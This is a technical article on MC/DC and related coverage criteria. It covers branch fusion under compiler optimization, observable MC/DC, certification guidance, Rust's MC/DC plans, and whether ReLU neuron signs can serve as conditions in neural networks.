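*If the diagram is a tree, tests that take every edge achieve MC/DC.* Every path ends with an edge into a terminal, and in a tree that edge determines the whole path, so tests that take every edge also take every path. Each condition can affect the decision, so there is a path on which it is true and a path on which it is false that end in opposite outcomes. The two paths are identical before the condition, because only one path leads to it. They have no conditions in common after it, because a shared condition would be reachable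 in two ways. Of the conditions that both runs evaluated, only this one had different values, so the runs are an independence pair.

*If the diagram is not a tree, some tests take every edge without achieving MC/DC.* Let m be the last condition that several paths reach, and let p be the last condition with an edge to m. Comar and colleagues prove that the other edge of p leads straight to an outcome, o. They then combine three groups of tests:

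- tests that reach p through each of its incoming edges and go straight to o;
- tests that go from p to m and still end at o;
- tests that avoid p and take all the remaining edges.

Together, the tests in these three groups take every edge, but the outcome is o whenever the program evaluates p, so they don't show that p matters under any variant of MC/DC. In the example, m is C, p is B and o is false. Test 2 belongs to the first group, test 3 to the second and test 1 to the third.

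The second half of the theorem assumes that the conditions can vary independently. If they can't, the tests that would break the guarantee may be impossible to run.

### Large decisions, three tests

Before proving the theorem, Comar and colleagues looked for counterexamples using Alloy, a program that searches small models of a logical problem. They searched for decisions whose edges three tests can cover and found examples with 3 to 11 conditions. These examples suggested a family of decisions with no upper limit on the number of conditions. The first decision in the family has a single condition. Each later one joins the previous decision to a new condition with AND, then joins the result to another new condition with OR.

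After two steps the decision is (((C0 AND C1) OR C2) AND C3) OR C4. These tests take all ten of its edges:

| C0 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | – | T | – | true |
| T | F | T | F | T | true |
| F | – | F | – | F | false |

The same pattern extends to any length. Three tests still take every edge, but MC/DC needs more tests as the length grows. By the strict standard of Comar and colleagues, the three tests demonstrate only C0. Under masking MC/DC, C4 would also count, because it decides the outcome in both the second and the third test. No more than two conditions can count, because two true outcomes and one false outcome form only two pairs with different outcomes.

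Chilenski and Kurtz compared branch coverage with MC/DC on the expression (A AND B) OR C. There are 70 ways to choose four of its eight possible inputs, and 32 of these test sets take every branch, but only 12 satisfy MC/DC. They also injected faults, such as an OR in place of an AND, into every type of three-condition expression. Test sets that took every branch detected 96 percent of the faults, and sets that satisfied MC/DC detected all of them. With four conditions, sets that took every branch detected 93 percent.

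The scoring favoured MC/DC somewhat. It counted a fault as detected if the outcome changed or if the tests no longer met the criterion on the faulty expression, and MC/DC is easier to violate. This probably explains why Chilenski and Kurtz list chains of a single operator, such as A OR B OR C OR D, among the expressions for which branch coverage is not equivalent to MC/DC. The diagram of that chain is a tree, so taking every edge requires all five of its paths, and those five tests contain a pair for each condition.

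Decisions without a tree are rare. Comar and colleagues found only 4 among the 1,026 decisions in GNATcoverage itself, and fewer than 1 percent in two industrial applications. When they tested GNATcoverage, recording the full branch history of every decision produced 5.06 gigabytes of data, while recording it only for the decisions that needed it produced 1.37 gigabytes, slightly more than the 1.33 gigabytes for branch coverage alone.

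They also translated the theorem into a rule that programmers can apply to source code. The programmer first moves every NOT inwards until it applies to a single condition. The diagram is then a tree as long as no AND has an OR in its left operand and no OR has an AND in its left operand. By this rule, `c && (a || b)` gives a tree and `(a || b) && c` does not, although both compute the same function. Programmers can't always reorder operands to get a tree, because an early condition may protect a later one, for example by checking that a divisor isn't zero.

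### What the totals lose

The two smallest test sets that take every branch of (A OR B) AND C show why totals for each branch can't replace a history:

| Test set | Tests, as values of A, B, C | Condition without a pair |
|---|---|---|
| AdaCore's | T–T, FF–, FTF | B |
| The alternative | T–F, FF–, FTT | A |

In both sets, A is true once and false twice, while B and C are each true once and false once. Even a tool that counted how often each branch went each way would get the same numbers from both sets. But the first set doesn't demonstrate B, and the second doesn't demonstrate A.

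The counts don't show which path execution took to C. It can get there directly from A or through B, and the totals at C combine the two. In AdaCore's tests, C was true on the direct path and false on the path through B. Only a record that links the values within a single evaluation can show this. GNATcoverage stores such a record for later analysis. GCC holds it in the two rows of bits until the evaluation ends. By then GCC has applied the masks, so it can safely merge the result into totals.

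Paths also rejoin between decisions, and MC/DC doesn't measure how the outcomes of separate decisions combine. *Prime Path Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) gives an example by John Regehr. A function sets a pointer to null if `a` is greater than 10, then reads through the pointer if `a` is less than 20. Tests with 5 and 25 give both decisions both outcomes, which is all that MC/DC requires of decisions with one condition. The function fails only for values from 11 to 19, which make both decisions true in the same run.

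GCC 15 added *prime path* coverage, which catches this. A path through the control-flow graph is prime if it visits no point twice, except that it may end where it started, and isn't part of a longer path of this kind. Covering all prime paths in Regehr's function requires a run in which both decisions are true.

Kvalsvik also proves that prime path coverage implies MC/DC. A decision's diagram has no loops, so every path through it is part of some prime path, and MC/DC needs only some of those paths. For a OR (b AND c) OR d, five of the six paths are enough for MC/DC, while prime path coverage requires all six. But n successive if-else statements have 2ⁿ prime paths, and by default GCC skips any function with more than 250,000 paths.

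### The same function written two ways

MC/DC requires each condition to affect the outcome of its decision, but that outcome may not affect anything else. A programmer could write `out = (a || b) && c` in two steps:

```
e = a || b;
out = e && c;
```

The program now has two decisions with two conditions each, and its behaviour is unchanged. Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, compare two test sets for this pair of programs, with values in the order a, b, c:

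| Test set | Two-step version | One-line version |
|---|---|---|
| TFF, FTF, FFT, TTT | satisfies MC/DC | fails |
| TFT, FTT, FFT, TFF | satisfies MC/DC | satisfies MC/DC |

In the first set, the tests that show `a` and `b` changing `e` are TFF, FTF and FFT. In TFF and FTF, `c` is false, so `out` is false whatever `e` is. Suppose the requirement was `a && b` and the programmer wrote `a || b` by mistake. The program would still give the correct value of `out` in all four tests of the first set, so they would miss the error. The second set exposes it, because TFT should give false but gives true.

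Rajan and colleagues then tried this on six avionics systems. They generated tests that satisfied MC/DC as far as possible on a version of each system with many intermediate variables, then ran the same tests on a version that combined those variables into larger expressions. Coverage fell by 29.5 percent on average. In one system it dropped from 100 percent to 13.6 percent, although both versions behaved the same way.

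Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) tested whether lower coverage also means finding fewer faults. For *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, they seeded hundreds to thousands of single faults into each of four avionics systems. In part of a cockpit display manager, a typical test set for the version with intermediate variables had 27 tests and found 1.46 percent of the faults by checking the outputs. A typical set for the combined version had 450 tests and found 67.78 percent. In the other three systems, the combined version's advantage was smaller, with the share of faults found rising from 85 to 89 percent, from 51 to 86 percent and from 61 to 75 percent.

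The larger test sets account for some of this difference. But when Gay and colleagues checked all internal variables as well as the outputs, the 27 tests found 72 percent of the faults. The tests had triggered most of the errors, but their effects had disappeared before reaching an output. Checking every internal variable is rarely practical because a tester would have to specify the correct value of each one.

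Developers can thus make MC/DC easier to achieve by splitting up their expressions, which Gay and colleagues describe as a way to "cheat" the criterion. Often, though, developers split expressions because named intermediate values make code easier to read. Gay and colleagues recommend keeping the readable version but measuring coverage on a combined one. Tests for the combined versions also achieved between 99 and 100 percent of the possible coverage on the split versions.

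### Effects that reach an output

Another solution is to change what the effect has to be an effect on. Whalen, Gay and colleagues, in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, define a condition as observable in a test if overwriting its value, while leaving the rest of the program alone, changes the program's output. Researchers perform the same kind of overwriting inside neural networks. *Observable MC/DC* requires two tests for every condition c in a program P:

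- a test t with P(t) ≠ P[true/c](t), where P[true/c] is the program with c forced to true;
- a test t with P(t) ≠ P[false/c](t), where P[false/c] is the program with c forced to false.

Forcing c to true can change the output only if c was false, so the two tests cover both of its values. Masking MC/DC has the same requirement, except that the decision's outcome must change instead of the program's output. Requiring a change in the output therefore keeps the number of obligations the same but makes each one harder to meet.

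Checking the definition directly would mean rerunning the tests for every forced value. Whalen and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one run. They label each condition with its name and value, and pass the label on to results computed from that condition. When both sides of an AND are true, the result keeps the labels of both. When only one side is false, the result keeps only that side's labels, because that side alone determined it. A condition value counts as covered once its label reaches an output.

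In the two-step program, test TFF gives `e` the label "a is true". The next line combines `e` with a false `c`, so `out` keeps only the label for `c`, and `a` is not counted as having mattered. In TFT, `c` is true, so the label for `a` reaches `out`.

The approximation can count conditions that made no difference. If a program sets `out` to 0 in both branches of a test on `c`, the label for `c` still reaches the output. Overwriting `c` would correctly show that it makes no difference, because the output would not change.

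Whalen and colleagues compared the criteria on four avionics systems and the control logic of a microwave oven, each in a split and a combined version. They created 250 faulty copies of each, discarded those that still behaved correctly, and generated the tests with a model checker, a program that searches all reachable states. The table gives the median percentage of faults found over ten test sets when only the outputs were checked.

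| System | Split, MC/DC | Split, observable | Combined, MC/DC | Combined, observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, part 1 | 3 | 91 | 82 | 88 |
| Display manager, part 2 | 77 | 96 | 95 | 97 |
| Lateral flight guidance | 55 | 95 | 92 | 97 |
| Vertical flight guidance | 41 | 98 | 80 | 96 |
| Microwave oven | 59 | 93 | 73 | 95 |

Observable MC/DC found more faults than MC/DC in every comparison. The paper's figure of up to 88 percent more is the difference in percentage points between 3 and 91 in the first row. Combining expressions improved the results for MC/DC by 14 to 79 points but changed those for observable MC/DC by no more than 3, so observable MC/DC depends far less on how the program is written.

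Test-set size explains part of the most extreme result, where the observable criterion used 236 tests and MC/DC used 26, but it doesn't explain the others. For the split version of lateral flight guidance, the observable criterion found 95 percent of the faults with 47 tests, and MC/DC found 55 percent with 51. For the combined version of vertical flight guidance, the observable criterion found 16 percentage points more of the faults with 272 tests than MC/DC did with 360.

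In *Ensuring the Observability of Structural Test Obligations*, Meng, Gay and Whalen repeated the experiment with 40 additional open-source systems and added the same requirement to branch, condition and decision coverage, which generally improved fault detection for these criteria too. The open-source systems were harder to test. When tests checked only the outputs, observable MC/DC found about 65 percent of the faults in them, compared with about 86 percent in the industrial systems. Both studies used artificial faults in programs all written in Lustre, a language engineers use to model control systems.

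The main drawback is that many obligations become impossible to meet. In the combined version of the first display system, tests could satisfy 98.1 percent of the MC/DC obligations but only 68.7 percent of the observable ones. Meng and colleagues attribute such losses partly to dead code, which can't influence any output, and partly to obligations that were too complex for their test generator. A developer seeking certification would have to determine which explanation applies to each unmet obligation. Whalen and colleagues could use their model checker to prove that the missing tests didn't exist, but a team that writes its tests by hand would need another way to show this.

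## When the compiler removes the branches

The methods described so far work only if each condition has its own branch in the compiled program. Compilers usually produce these branches when optimization is off. With optimization on, a compiler may use any instructions that give the same result, and the fastest ones often contain fewer branches than the source has conditions.

Weiss and Schulz show how this affects tools that rely on *control-flow trace*. Many processors contain hardware that records which way each conditional branch went while a program runs. A decoder can use this record and a copy of the program to work out every instruction the processor executed, without any change to the program. But the trace normally leaves out the values in registers and memory, so a condition is visible only if it changes the path of execution.

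Both authors work for Accemic Technologies, which sells tools for this kind of trace. The company has applied for a patent on the remedy they describe, naming Weiss as the inventor.

### Two conditions in one branch

Their first example calls a function when two numbers are both zero:

```
if ((a == 0) && (b == 0))
    act();
```

Without optimization, Clang 22.1 produces one branch for each condition on 64-bit Arm processors. At `-O3`, a high optimization level, it produces one branch for both:

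```
orr w8, w1, w0
cbz w8, .LBB0_2
```

The first instruction combines `a` and `b` with a bitwise OR, which sets each bit of the result to 1 if that bit is 1 in either number, so the result is zero only when both numbers are zero. The second instruction jumps to the call if the result is zero. The compiler can evaluate both conditions at once because reading `b` is harmless even when `a` already determines the outcome.

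The program's behaviour still depends on both conditions, since making either number non-zero prevents the call. The trace no longer separates them:

| a | b | History in the source | Unoptimized branches | Optimized branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | [T, T] | not taken, not taken | taken |
| 0 | 1 | [T, F] | not taken, taken | not taken |
| 1 | 7 | [F, –] | taken | not taken |

In the optimized program, the last two tests leave the same trace. A taken branch means that both conditions were true, but an untaken branch doesn't show which condition was false. The trace can therefore establish decision coverage but not MC/DC.

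The table also shows that a "taken" branch doesn't always mean "true". The unoptimized program jumps when a condition is false, and the optimized one jumps when the decision is true. A tool has to determine which direction the compiler chose before it can report which outcome is missing.

### No branch at all

The second example is a conditional assignment, `b = (a == 0) ? 42 : b;`, which sets `b` to 42 if `a` is zero and otherwise leaves it unchanged. At `-O3`, Clang uses a single instruction to choose between the two values, `csel` on 64-bit Arm or `cmovne` on Intel-compatible processors. The processor executes this instruction every time, whichever value it selects. If every test sets `a` to 5, the trace still shows that the instruction ran, so a tool that checks only whether instructions ran could report the assignment as covered even though `b` was never set to 42.

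Whole decisions can disappear in the same way. In *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software*, Weiss, Schulz and Wittner (2026) compile a function that returns 1 if `(A && B) || C` is true and 0 otherwise. For a RISC-V processor at `-O3`, GCC converts each variable to 0 or 1, combines the values with AND and OR instructions, and returns the result. The compiled function has no conditional branch, so the trace doesn't even contain the outcome of the decision.

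*Debug information*, which links machine instructions to source lines, can't restore a missing branch and may be incomplete for the branches that remain. Weiss and Schulz compiled a two-condition decision inside a macro, a named piece of code that the compiler pastes in wherever the name appears. At optimization level `-O2`, Clang labelled the first condition with the line that used the macro and the second with line 0, which means that no source line is known.

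### When the compiler measures coverage itself

Fusion can also affect coverage tools built into compilers. For the first example, GCC 15.2 without optimization lists four condition outcomes, true and false for each condition. At `-O1` and above, it lists only two. The first and third tests in the table are then enough for a full score, although MC/DC requires all three. Nothing in the report shows that a condition has disappeared, so a tester would have to compare optimization levels or inspect the compiled program to notice.

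Clang 22.1 keeps both conditions at every optimization level because it identifies them in the source before optimization and inserts instructions that record their values. The optimizer can't remove these instructions, so the two conditions stay separate in the instrumented program.

This protects conditions only if the programmer wrote them separately. When Weiss and Schulz rewrote the decision in equivalent ways, for example by using a bitwise operator or combining the comparisons by hand, neither compiler reported the original two-condition obligation. As with the split expressions that Rajan and colleagues studied, the coverage requirement depends on how the programmer writes the function.

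### Three separate questions

A single coverage percentage can't show whether a test was missing or the tool was unable to see its effect. Weiss and Schulz therefore divide the result into three questions about each *obligation*, meaning one item that the criterion requires the tests to show:

- **Trace completeness:** did the tool observe the whole execution?
- **Source attribution:** can it assign what it observed to the right obligation without ambiguity?
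- **Coverage achieved:** did the tests meet the obligation?

For the fused decision, the trace can be complete even though the tool can't tell which condition made the outcome false. Better trace hardware wouldn't help, because the compiled program doesn't have a separate branch for each condition.

Weiss and Schulz's rule for such cases is to report the obligation as *unresolved*. The tool must not count it as covered or remove it from the total. Suppose a program has 200 obligations, of which the tool can attribute 150, and the tests meet 147 of those. The same results could produce three different headlines:

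| Treatment of the other 50 | Reported coverage |
|---|---|
| Remove them from the total | 147 of 150, or 98% |
| Count them as covered | 197 of 200, or 98.5% |
| Report them as unresolved | 147 of 200, with 3 missed and 50 unresolved |

The tester can learn only from the last result that a quarter of the obligations need some other form of evidence. The tests may have met all 50 of these obligations, so it would also be wrong to report them as missed. If the team excludes an obligation, for instance because no input can reach it, the report lists it separately with a reason.

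Weiss and Schulz also record whether the compiler preserved, split, merged, duplicated or eliminated each obligation. They separately classify each region of compiled code as directly attributable, ambiguous, generated by the compiler or unmapped. A tool needs both records because one instruction can serve two conditions, as `orr` does, and the compiled program can contain several copies of a condition.

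The tool may also assign branches to the wrong conditions if it decodes the trace with a different build of the program than the one that produced it. Weiss and Schulz recommend comparing build identifiers or cryptographic hashes, since two different builds can have the same filename.

### Keeping or restoring the branches

The simplest remedy is to measure a less optimized build. This usually keeps the branches, although even `-O0`, the setting for no optimization, permits some transformations. But the team is then measuring a different program from the one it ships. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1052 Complier Clarifications* (2019), an informational paper by a user group for the aviation standards, points out that changing compiler options can invalidate earlier tests and coverage analyses. The team must either justify applying the results to the optimized build or ship the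 slower one.

A team can instead keep optimization on but turn off the transformations that remove branches. GCC has options that stop it from converting branches to conditional instructions in specific cases, but later stages of compilation can still produce such instructions. Avoiding the `? :` operator in the source isn't enough either, because compilers also convert ordinary `if` statements. The team therefore has to check the final machine code. The coverage requirement also affects how the product is compiled, which may make it slower.

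Instrumentation records the conditions directly, but the extra instructions make the program larger and slower. When Weiss and colleagues ran a test of the SQLite database on an Arm processor, GCC's ordinary coverage counters increased code size by 62.5 percent and running time by 147 percent. They describe these figures as indicative because they come from one workload, and acknowledge that the overhead can be close to zero in others. In a program whose tasks run in parallel, even a small change in timing may hide an error or create one.

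Accemic's patent application proposes adding branches without adding counters. Before compilation, a tool inserts markers into the source code that force the true and false outcomes of each condition to lead to different places in the compiled program. The markers do no useful work and write nothing to memory, but the trace shows which ones the processor reached.

Weiss and Schulz tested this on the two-condition decision, compiled with GCC at `-O3`. They ran each of the three tests from the table four times. The trace showed 12 evaluations of the first condition and 8 of the second, as short-circuit evaluation predicts, and the tool recovered all 12 histories. On the same processor, three evaluations took 508 clock cycles with the markers instead of 442, an average of 22 more per evaluation. In a build for another processor, the markers increased the code for the decision from 10 to 22 bytes.

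The experiment shows that the method can work, but it tested only one small decision, so it gives little indication of the overhead for a whole program. Developers would also have to check that the markers survive each new build. Both the original and marked versions already used three options that stop the compiler from merging similar code.

### Counting more than branches

*Toward Rigorous Object-Code Coverage Criteria* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) changes the definition of a branch instead of changing the compiler. *Object branch coverage*, the usual criterion for compiled code, requires tests to take both directions of every conditional jump. On Intel-compatible processors, these jumps read bits called *flags*, which earlier instructions set to record, for example, whether two values were equal. Other instructions read the same flags without jumping, such as `cmovne`, which copies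 a value or not depending on a flag.

*Flag-use object branch coverage* also includes these instructions. The tests must exercise each distinct behaviour of every instruction that reads a flag, except for flags reserved for the system. For `cmovne`, one test must copy the value and another must leave the old value in place. This requirement would expose the missing test in the conditional assignment above.

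Byun and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a function that turns a grade into "pass" or "fail". Grades a, b and c should pass, and d and f should fail. For any other grade, such as e, the function reads outside its table of answers. The printed code also has the two answers in the wrong order, so the discussion here uses the correct order.

Without optimization, GCC uses five conditional jumps, and object branch coverage requires all six grades from a to f. When GCC optimizes for size, only one jump remains, which separates d and f from everything else. Tests with grades a and d cover both directions of that jump but miss the error. The optimized program also contains an `sbb` instruction, which subtracts an extra one if a flag is set, and it behaves one way for a, b and c and another for e. Flag-use coverage therefore requires a test with an invalid grade such as e, which exposes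 the error.

Even so, three tests satisfy flag-use coverage here, while MC/DC requires six. GCC merged the conditions for d and f by clearing the only bit that differs between the two letters, so one jump handles both. Flag-use coverage can recover a choice that the compiler moved into another instruction, but it can't separate conditions that the compiler merged.

To measure the effect on fault detection, Byun and colleagues seeded 250 faults into each of five embedded programs, including two versions of a microwave oven controller. They compiled the programs with GCC, Clang and CompCert, using five optimization levels for each compiler. CompCert's optimizations have been mathematically proved correct. For each criterion and compiler setting, they selected 40 test sets from the same large pool and compared the programs' outputs.

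The effect of optimization was largest for the oven controller whose code a tool had generated from a model. With Clang, the median share of faults found by object branch coverage fell from 53 percent without optimization to 28 percent at `-O3`. Averaged over all compilers and levels, the percentages were:

| Program | Object branch | Flag-use | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave oven, generated | 45.4 | 54.7 | 65.6 |
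| Microwave oven, handwritten | 63.2 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Infusion pump | 11.3 | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Docking approach | 18.9 | 20.7 | 17.3 |
| Cruise controller | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

Flag-use coverage beat object branch coverage for every program. Byun and colleagues call it comparable to MC/DC, but it scored 11 percentage points lower for the generated oven controller. The scores are useful mainly for comparison within each row, because the researchers didn't remove faulty copies that behaved correctly. The cruise controller also has only one true-or-false output, so few faults could become visible.

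The new criterion reduced the influence of the compiler but did not eliminate it. Optimization level had a statistically significant effect on object branch coverage in 11 of the 15 combinations of program and compiler, and on flag-use coverage in 10. The four combinations with no significant effect on object branch coverage all used CompCert, which kept the number of jumps almost constant. This supports the explanation that lost jumps weaken the tests. But lost jumps can't be the only cause, because the scores for the handwritten oven controller also varied while its number of jumps hardly changed.

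Flag-use coverage also requires a tool that can observe the flags or the choices based on them. Byun and colleagues used a system that inserts recording code into the program as it runs, which gives up the main advantage of hardware trace.

### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators allow developers to measure coverage on compiled code, but developers must justify doing so. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a proposed memorandum from the European aviation regulator, asks applicants to show that coverage of object (compiled) code and coverage of source code "provide the same level of assurance". The US Federal Aviation Administration also requires evidence of equivalence.

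The memorandum is non-binding but gives specific conditions. Coverage of the compiled program should require the same minimum number of tests as coverage of the source, and the tests should come from the requirements. Developers should supply evidence for every assumption they make about the compiler at the optimization settings they use. They should be able to trace the compiled code back to the source and explain whether their coding rules prohibit using bitwise operators in place of logical AND and OR.

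Object branch coverage of the fused decision fails the first condition because it requires only two tests, while MC/DC requires three. Flag-use coverage also fails this condition in the grade example. The problem can arise even if the compiler keeps every branch, as Chilenski and Kurtz showed for (A OR B) AND C.

EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), a proposed update for projects under the newer standard DO-178C, omits the section on object code because DO-178C clarifies the subject. Projects under the older DO-178B were to keep using the first memorandum.

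Source coverage also has a gap, because compilers can add code with no counterpart in the source. According to LDRA, a vendor of testing tools, DO-178C requires additional verification of such code for level A. Chilenski and Kurtz give an example from Java, where a `finally` block contains code that must run however the program leaves the preceding block. One compiler copied the `finally` code to each exit, so a single test could cover it in the source without running the other copies. For object-oriented programs, they recommended either measuring coverage of both source and compiled code or tracing the compiled code back to the source at levels A, B and C.

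### The cost of tracking conditions in Rust

A compiler that records conditions before optimization, as Clang does, makes it unnecessary to reconstruct them later, but its developers have to maintain the recording code. The Rust compiler gained experimental MC/DC support of this kind in 2024, but it was removed in 2025.

Zalathar calls the feature "a major burden on overall maintenance of coverage instrumentation" in *coverage*, the description of the change that removed it. Zalathar had accepted the original code with little scrutiny, hoping that contributors would improve it over time. But it remained incomplete and hindered other work, including better coverage of macros. It also prevented some changes that would have made fuller MC/DC support easier to add.

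The Rust developers have since accepted a goal for 2026 to rebuild the feature. The Rust Project's *Implement and Maintain MC/DC Coverage Support* explains why a separate tool that rewrites source code isn't a practical alternative. Such a tool would have to expand the program's macros and write the result back as valid Rust, which the developers know of no way to do. Banning macros isn't realistic either, because even Rust's core library uses them extensively.

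The previous version was mainly one person's work. This time AdaCore, the company behind GNATcoverage, has offered engineers for development and long-term maintenance. The plan also requires the compiler team to review the design before anyone implements it. The 2026 target is only an experimental option that covers the core uses, and a stable version would need a further goal.

The first version will handle expressions made of true-or-false conditions. It will leave out *pattern matching*, in which a program chooses what to do by comparing the form of a value with a list of templates. The Rust Project calls this one of the main ways to make decisions in the language, but a proposal for applying MC/DC to patterns doesn't yet cover constructs with several patterns. AdaCore plans to tell its customers to avoid pattern matching at first.

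## What could count as a condition inside a neural network

A neural network runs as ordinary compiled code, so a tester could apply MC/DC to that code. This would reveal little about what the network has learned, because the code mostly multiplies, adds and applies functions such as ReLU in the same order for every input, and few of its branches depend on the input.

*DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced a way to test networks by monitoring their neurons, compares code coverage with neuron coverage on 15 networks that classify images, steer cars or detect malicious files. For each network, ten random test inputs ran every line of the Python code. The same inputs raised at most 33.1 percent of a network's neurons above a chosen activation level, and only 0.3 percent in one image classifier.

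MC/DC is much stricter than line coverage, but it wouldn't help here. If a programmer writes ReLU as a loop that checks `if (u > 0)` for each neuron, the source contains one decision with one condition, however many neurons the network has. A single input that turns one neuron on and another off makes this decision both true and false, which is all that MC/DC requires. The compiler may also replace the `if` with a branch-free instruction.

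*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that covering statements, decisions or paths reveals little about whether a learned component behaves correctly. Covering every weight would be no better, according to the paper, because the behaviour depends on all the weights together. Any useful conditions must therefore come from the values the network computes.

### Four questions for a candidate

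MC/DC relies on four properties of a source-code condition such as `speed > 80`:

- **Does it take two values?** The comparison is either true or false.
- **Is the cut-off given?** The programmer wrote 80, so the tester doesn't have to choose a number.
- **Does it belong to an identifiable decision?** The source shows which expression contains it.
- **Does the outcome depend on the conditions alone?** Once the tester knows that `speed > 80` is true, it makes no difference to the decision whether the speed is 81 or 200.

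None of the candidates inside a network has all four properties.

| Candidate | Two values | Cut-off given | Identifiable decision | Outcome depends on conditions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a ReLU neuron | yes | yes | analyst must choose | no |
| Smooth gate | no | no | analyst must choose | no |
| Attention weight | no | no | analyst must choose | no |
| Dictionary feature | only after rounding | no | analyst must choose | only in a modified network |
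| Choice of expert | yes | yes, but it moves | analyst must choose | no |

### The sign of a ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron switches from off to on at zero, but analysts sometimes use a different threshold. *DeepXplore* rescaled the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and counted a neuron as covered if its rescaled activation was above 0.75. Raising the threshold lowered the coverage that the same inputs achieved. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) found that two inputs could activate every neuron in LeNet-1, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, when the threshold was zero.

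A neuron whose sum is exactly zero also needs a convention. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) counts it as on, while *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) counts it as off. In one of their worked examples, Sun and colleagues record no change of sign when a neuron goes from 1 to exactly 0.

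It is less clear which decision a neuron belongs to. Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed into it from the previous layer as its conditions. The network's connections determine this grouping, but in a fully connected layer each neuron is a condition of every decision in the next layer, and none of those decisions appears in a requirement. A tester could instead choose a decision at the output, such as "the label is 7", and treat all the neurons that feed into the output as its conditions.

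### A network with two neurons

Whichever decision the tester chooses, its outcome may depend on more than which neurons are on. This network takes a single number, x:

```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(x - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

Suppose a program acts on the decision "y above 0.25". The network has three activation patterns:

| Input | h1 | h2 | y | Is y above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | off | off | 0 | no |
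| 0 < x ≤ 1 | on | off | x | only if x > 0.25 |
| x > 1 | on | on | 2 − x | only if x < 1.75 |

The fourth pattern, with h1 off and h2 on, can't occur because any x above 1 is also above 0.

In each row, y follows one linear formula. This holds for ReLU networks of any size, because only multiplication and addition remain once the pattern is fixed. The inputs that share a pattern form an *activation region*. A *linear region* is an area of inputs where the network computes a single linear function. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions. It can have fewer, since neighbouring patterns sometimes give the same formula.

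At both x = 0.2 and x = 0.5, h1 is on and h2 is off. But y is 0.2 at the first input, which makes the decision false, and 0.5 at the second, which makes it true. So the on/off conditions alone don't determine the decision.

This undermines the definition of MC/DC. The following three tests appear to satisfy it:

| x | h1 | h2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | off | off | false |
| 0.5 | on | off | true |
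| 2 | on | on | false |

The first two tests look like an independence pair for h1, and the last two look like a pair for h2. If the tester replaces 0.5 with 0.2, the on/off values stay the same, but all three outcomes become false and both pairs disappear. This can't happen in software, because two tests with the same condition values always have the same outcome.

The pairs can also contradict each other. Between x = 0.5 and x = 2, h2 turns on and the decision goes from true to false. Between x = 0.2 and x = 1.5, h2 also turns on, but the decision goes from false to true. h1 is on in all four tests. A true-or-false function of h1 and h2 could show only one of these effects, because with h1 fixed, each value of h2 has a single outcome.

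When two tests differ in only one condition, the change in outcome may still be due to the size of x. Between x = 0.2 and x = 0.5, for example, the outcome changes even though no condition does.

Masking has the same problem, because it depends on what flipping a condition would do, and "turn h2 on" doesn't specify a value. At x = 0.5, setting h2 to 0.1 gives y = 0.3, and the decision stays true. Setting h2 to 0.2 gives y = 0.1, and the decision becomes false.

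Larger networks behave the same way. In an example network from Sun and colleagues, the input (0, 1) gives the three neurons of one layer the values 1, 0 and 1, and the input (0.1, 0.5) gives them the values 0.9, 0 and 0.4. No neuron in that layer switches on or off between the two inputs. But a neuron in the next layer multiplies these values by 3, 6 and −5 and adds the results, so its sum rises from −2 to 0.7 and it switches on. Sun and colleagues knew this could happen and defined additional criteria for it.

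The two-neuron network's decision can be written as an AND of two conditions, x > 0.25 and x < 1.75, and the inputs 1, 2 and 0 satisfy MC/DC for it. But neither condition is the sign of a neuron. The numbers 0.25 and 1.75 come from combining the weights with the cut-off on y, separately for each activation region. The next section describes networks for which deriving such conditions is practical.

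### How many patterns real networks show

The number of activation regions affects how practical this is. A network with m ReLU neurons has 2ᵐ conceivable patterns, but many of them may be impossible. Hanin and Rolnick give a standard formula for a single layer of m neurons with n inputs, assuming that the weights have no special alignment:

number of regions = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m neurons. For two neurons and one input, the formula gives 1 + 2 = 3, as in the example. For 96 neurons and two inputs, it gives 4,657, out of about 8 × 10²⁸ conceivable patterns.

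Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the weights, deeper networks don't on average have far more regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons, although in theory they can. For a network with more neurons than inputs, the average number of regions in a given volume of input space grows at most like the number of neurons raised to the number of inputs, whatever the depth. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorize random labels for points in a plane. The networks started with about 4,608 regions, as a simplified version of the formula predicts, and the number never rose by more than a small factor.

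For networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the number of regions in two-dimensional slices through the space of images began at about half the square of the number of neurons. It changed little during training.

However, a slice contains only a tiny part of that space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a network with 96 neurons has more inputs than neurons, and the theorem allows all 2⁹⁶ patterns. By the formula above, a first layer of 32 neurons can produce all 2³² patterns, or about 4.3 billion, if the pixels can take any values. The "surprisingly few" patterns in the title therefore refer to networks with few inputs, or to small slices.

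*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) also finds far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. For layers of 128 neurons, the estimated number of regions rose 61 percent, from 4,399 at depth 2 to about 7,060 at depth 4, while the upper bound grew by a factor of 66 million. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the confidence intervals match two runs per network size instead of the stated five.

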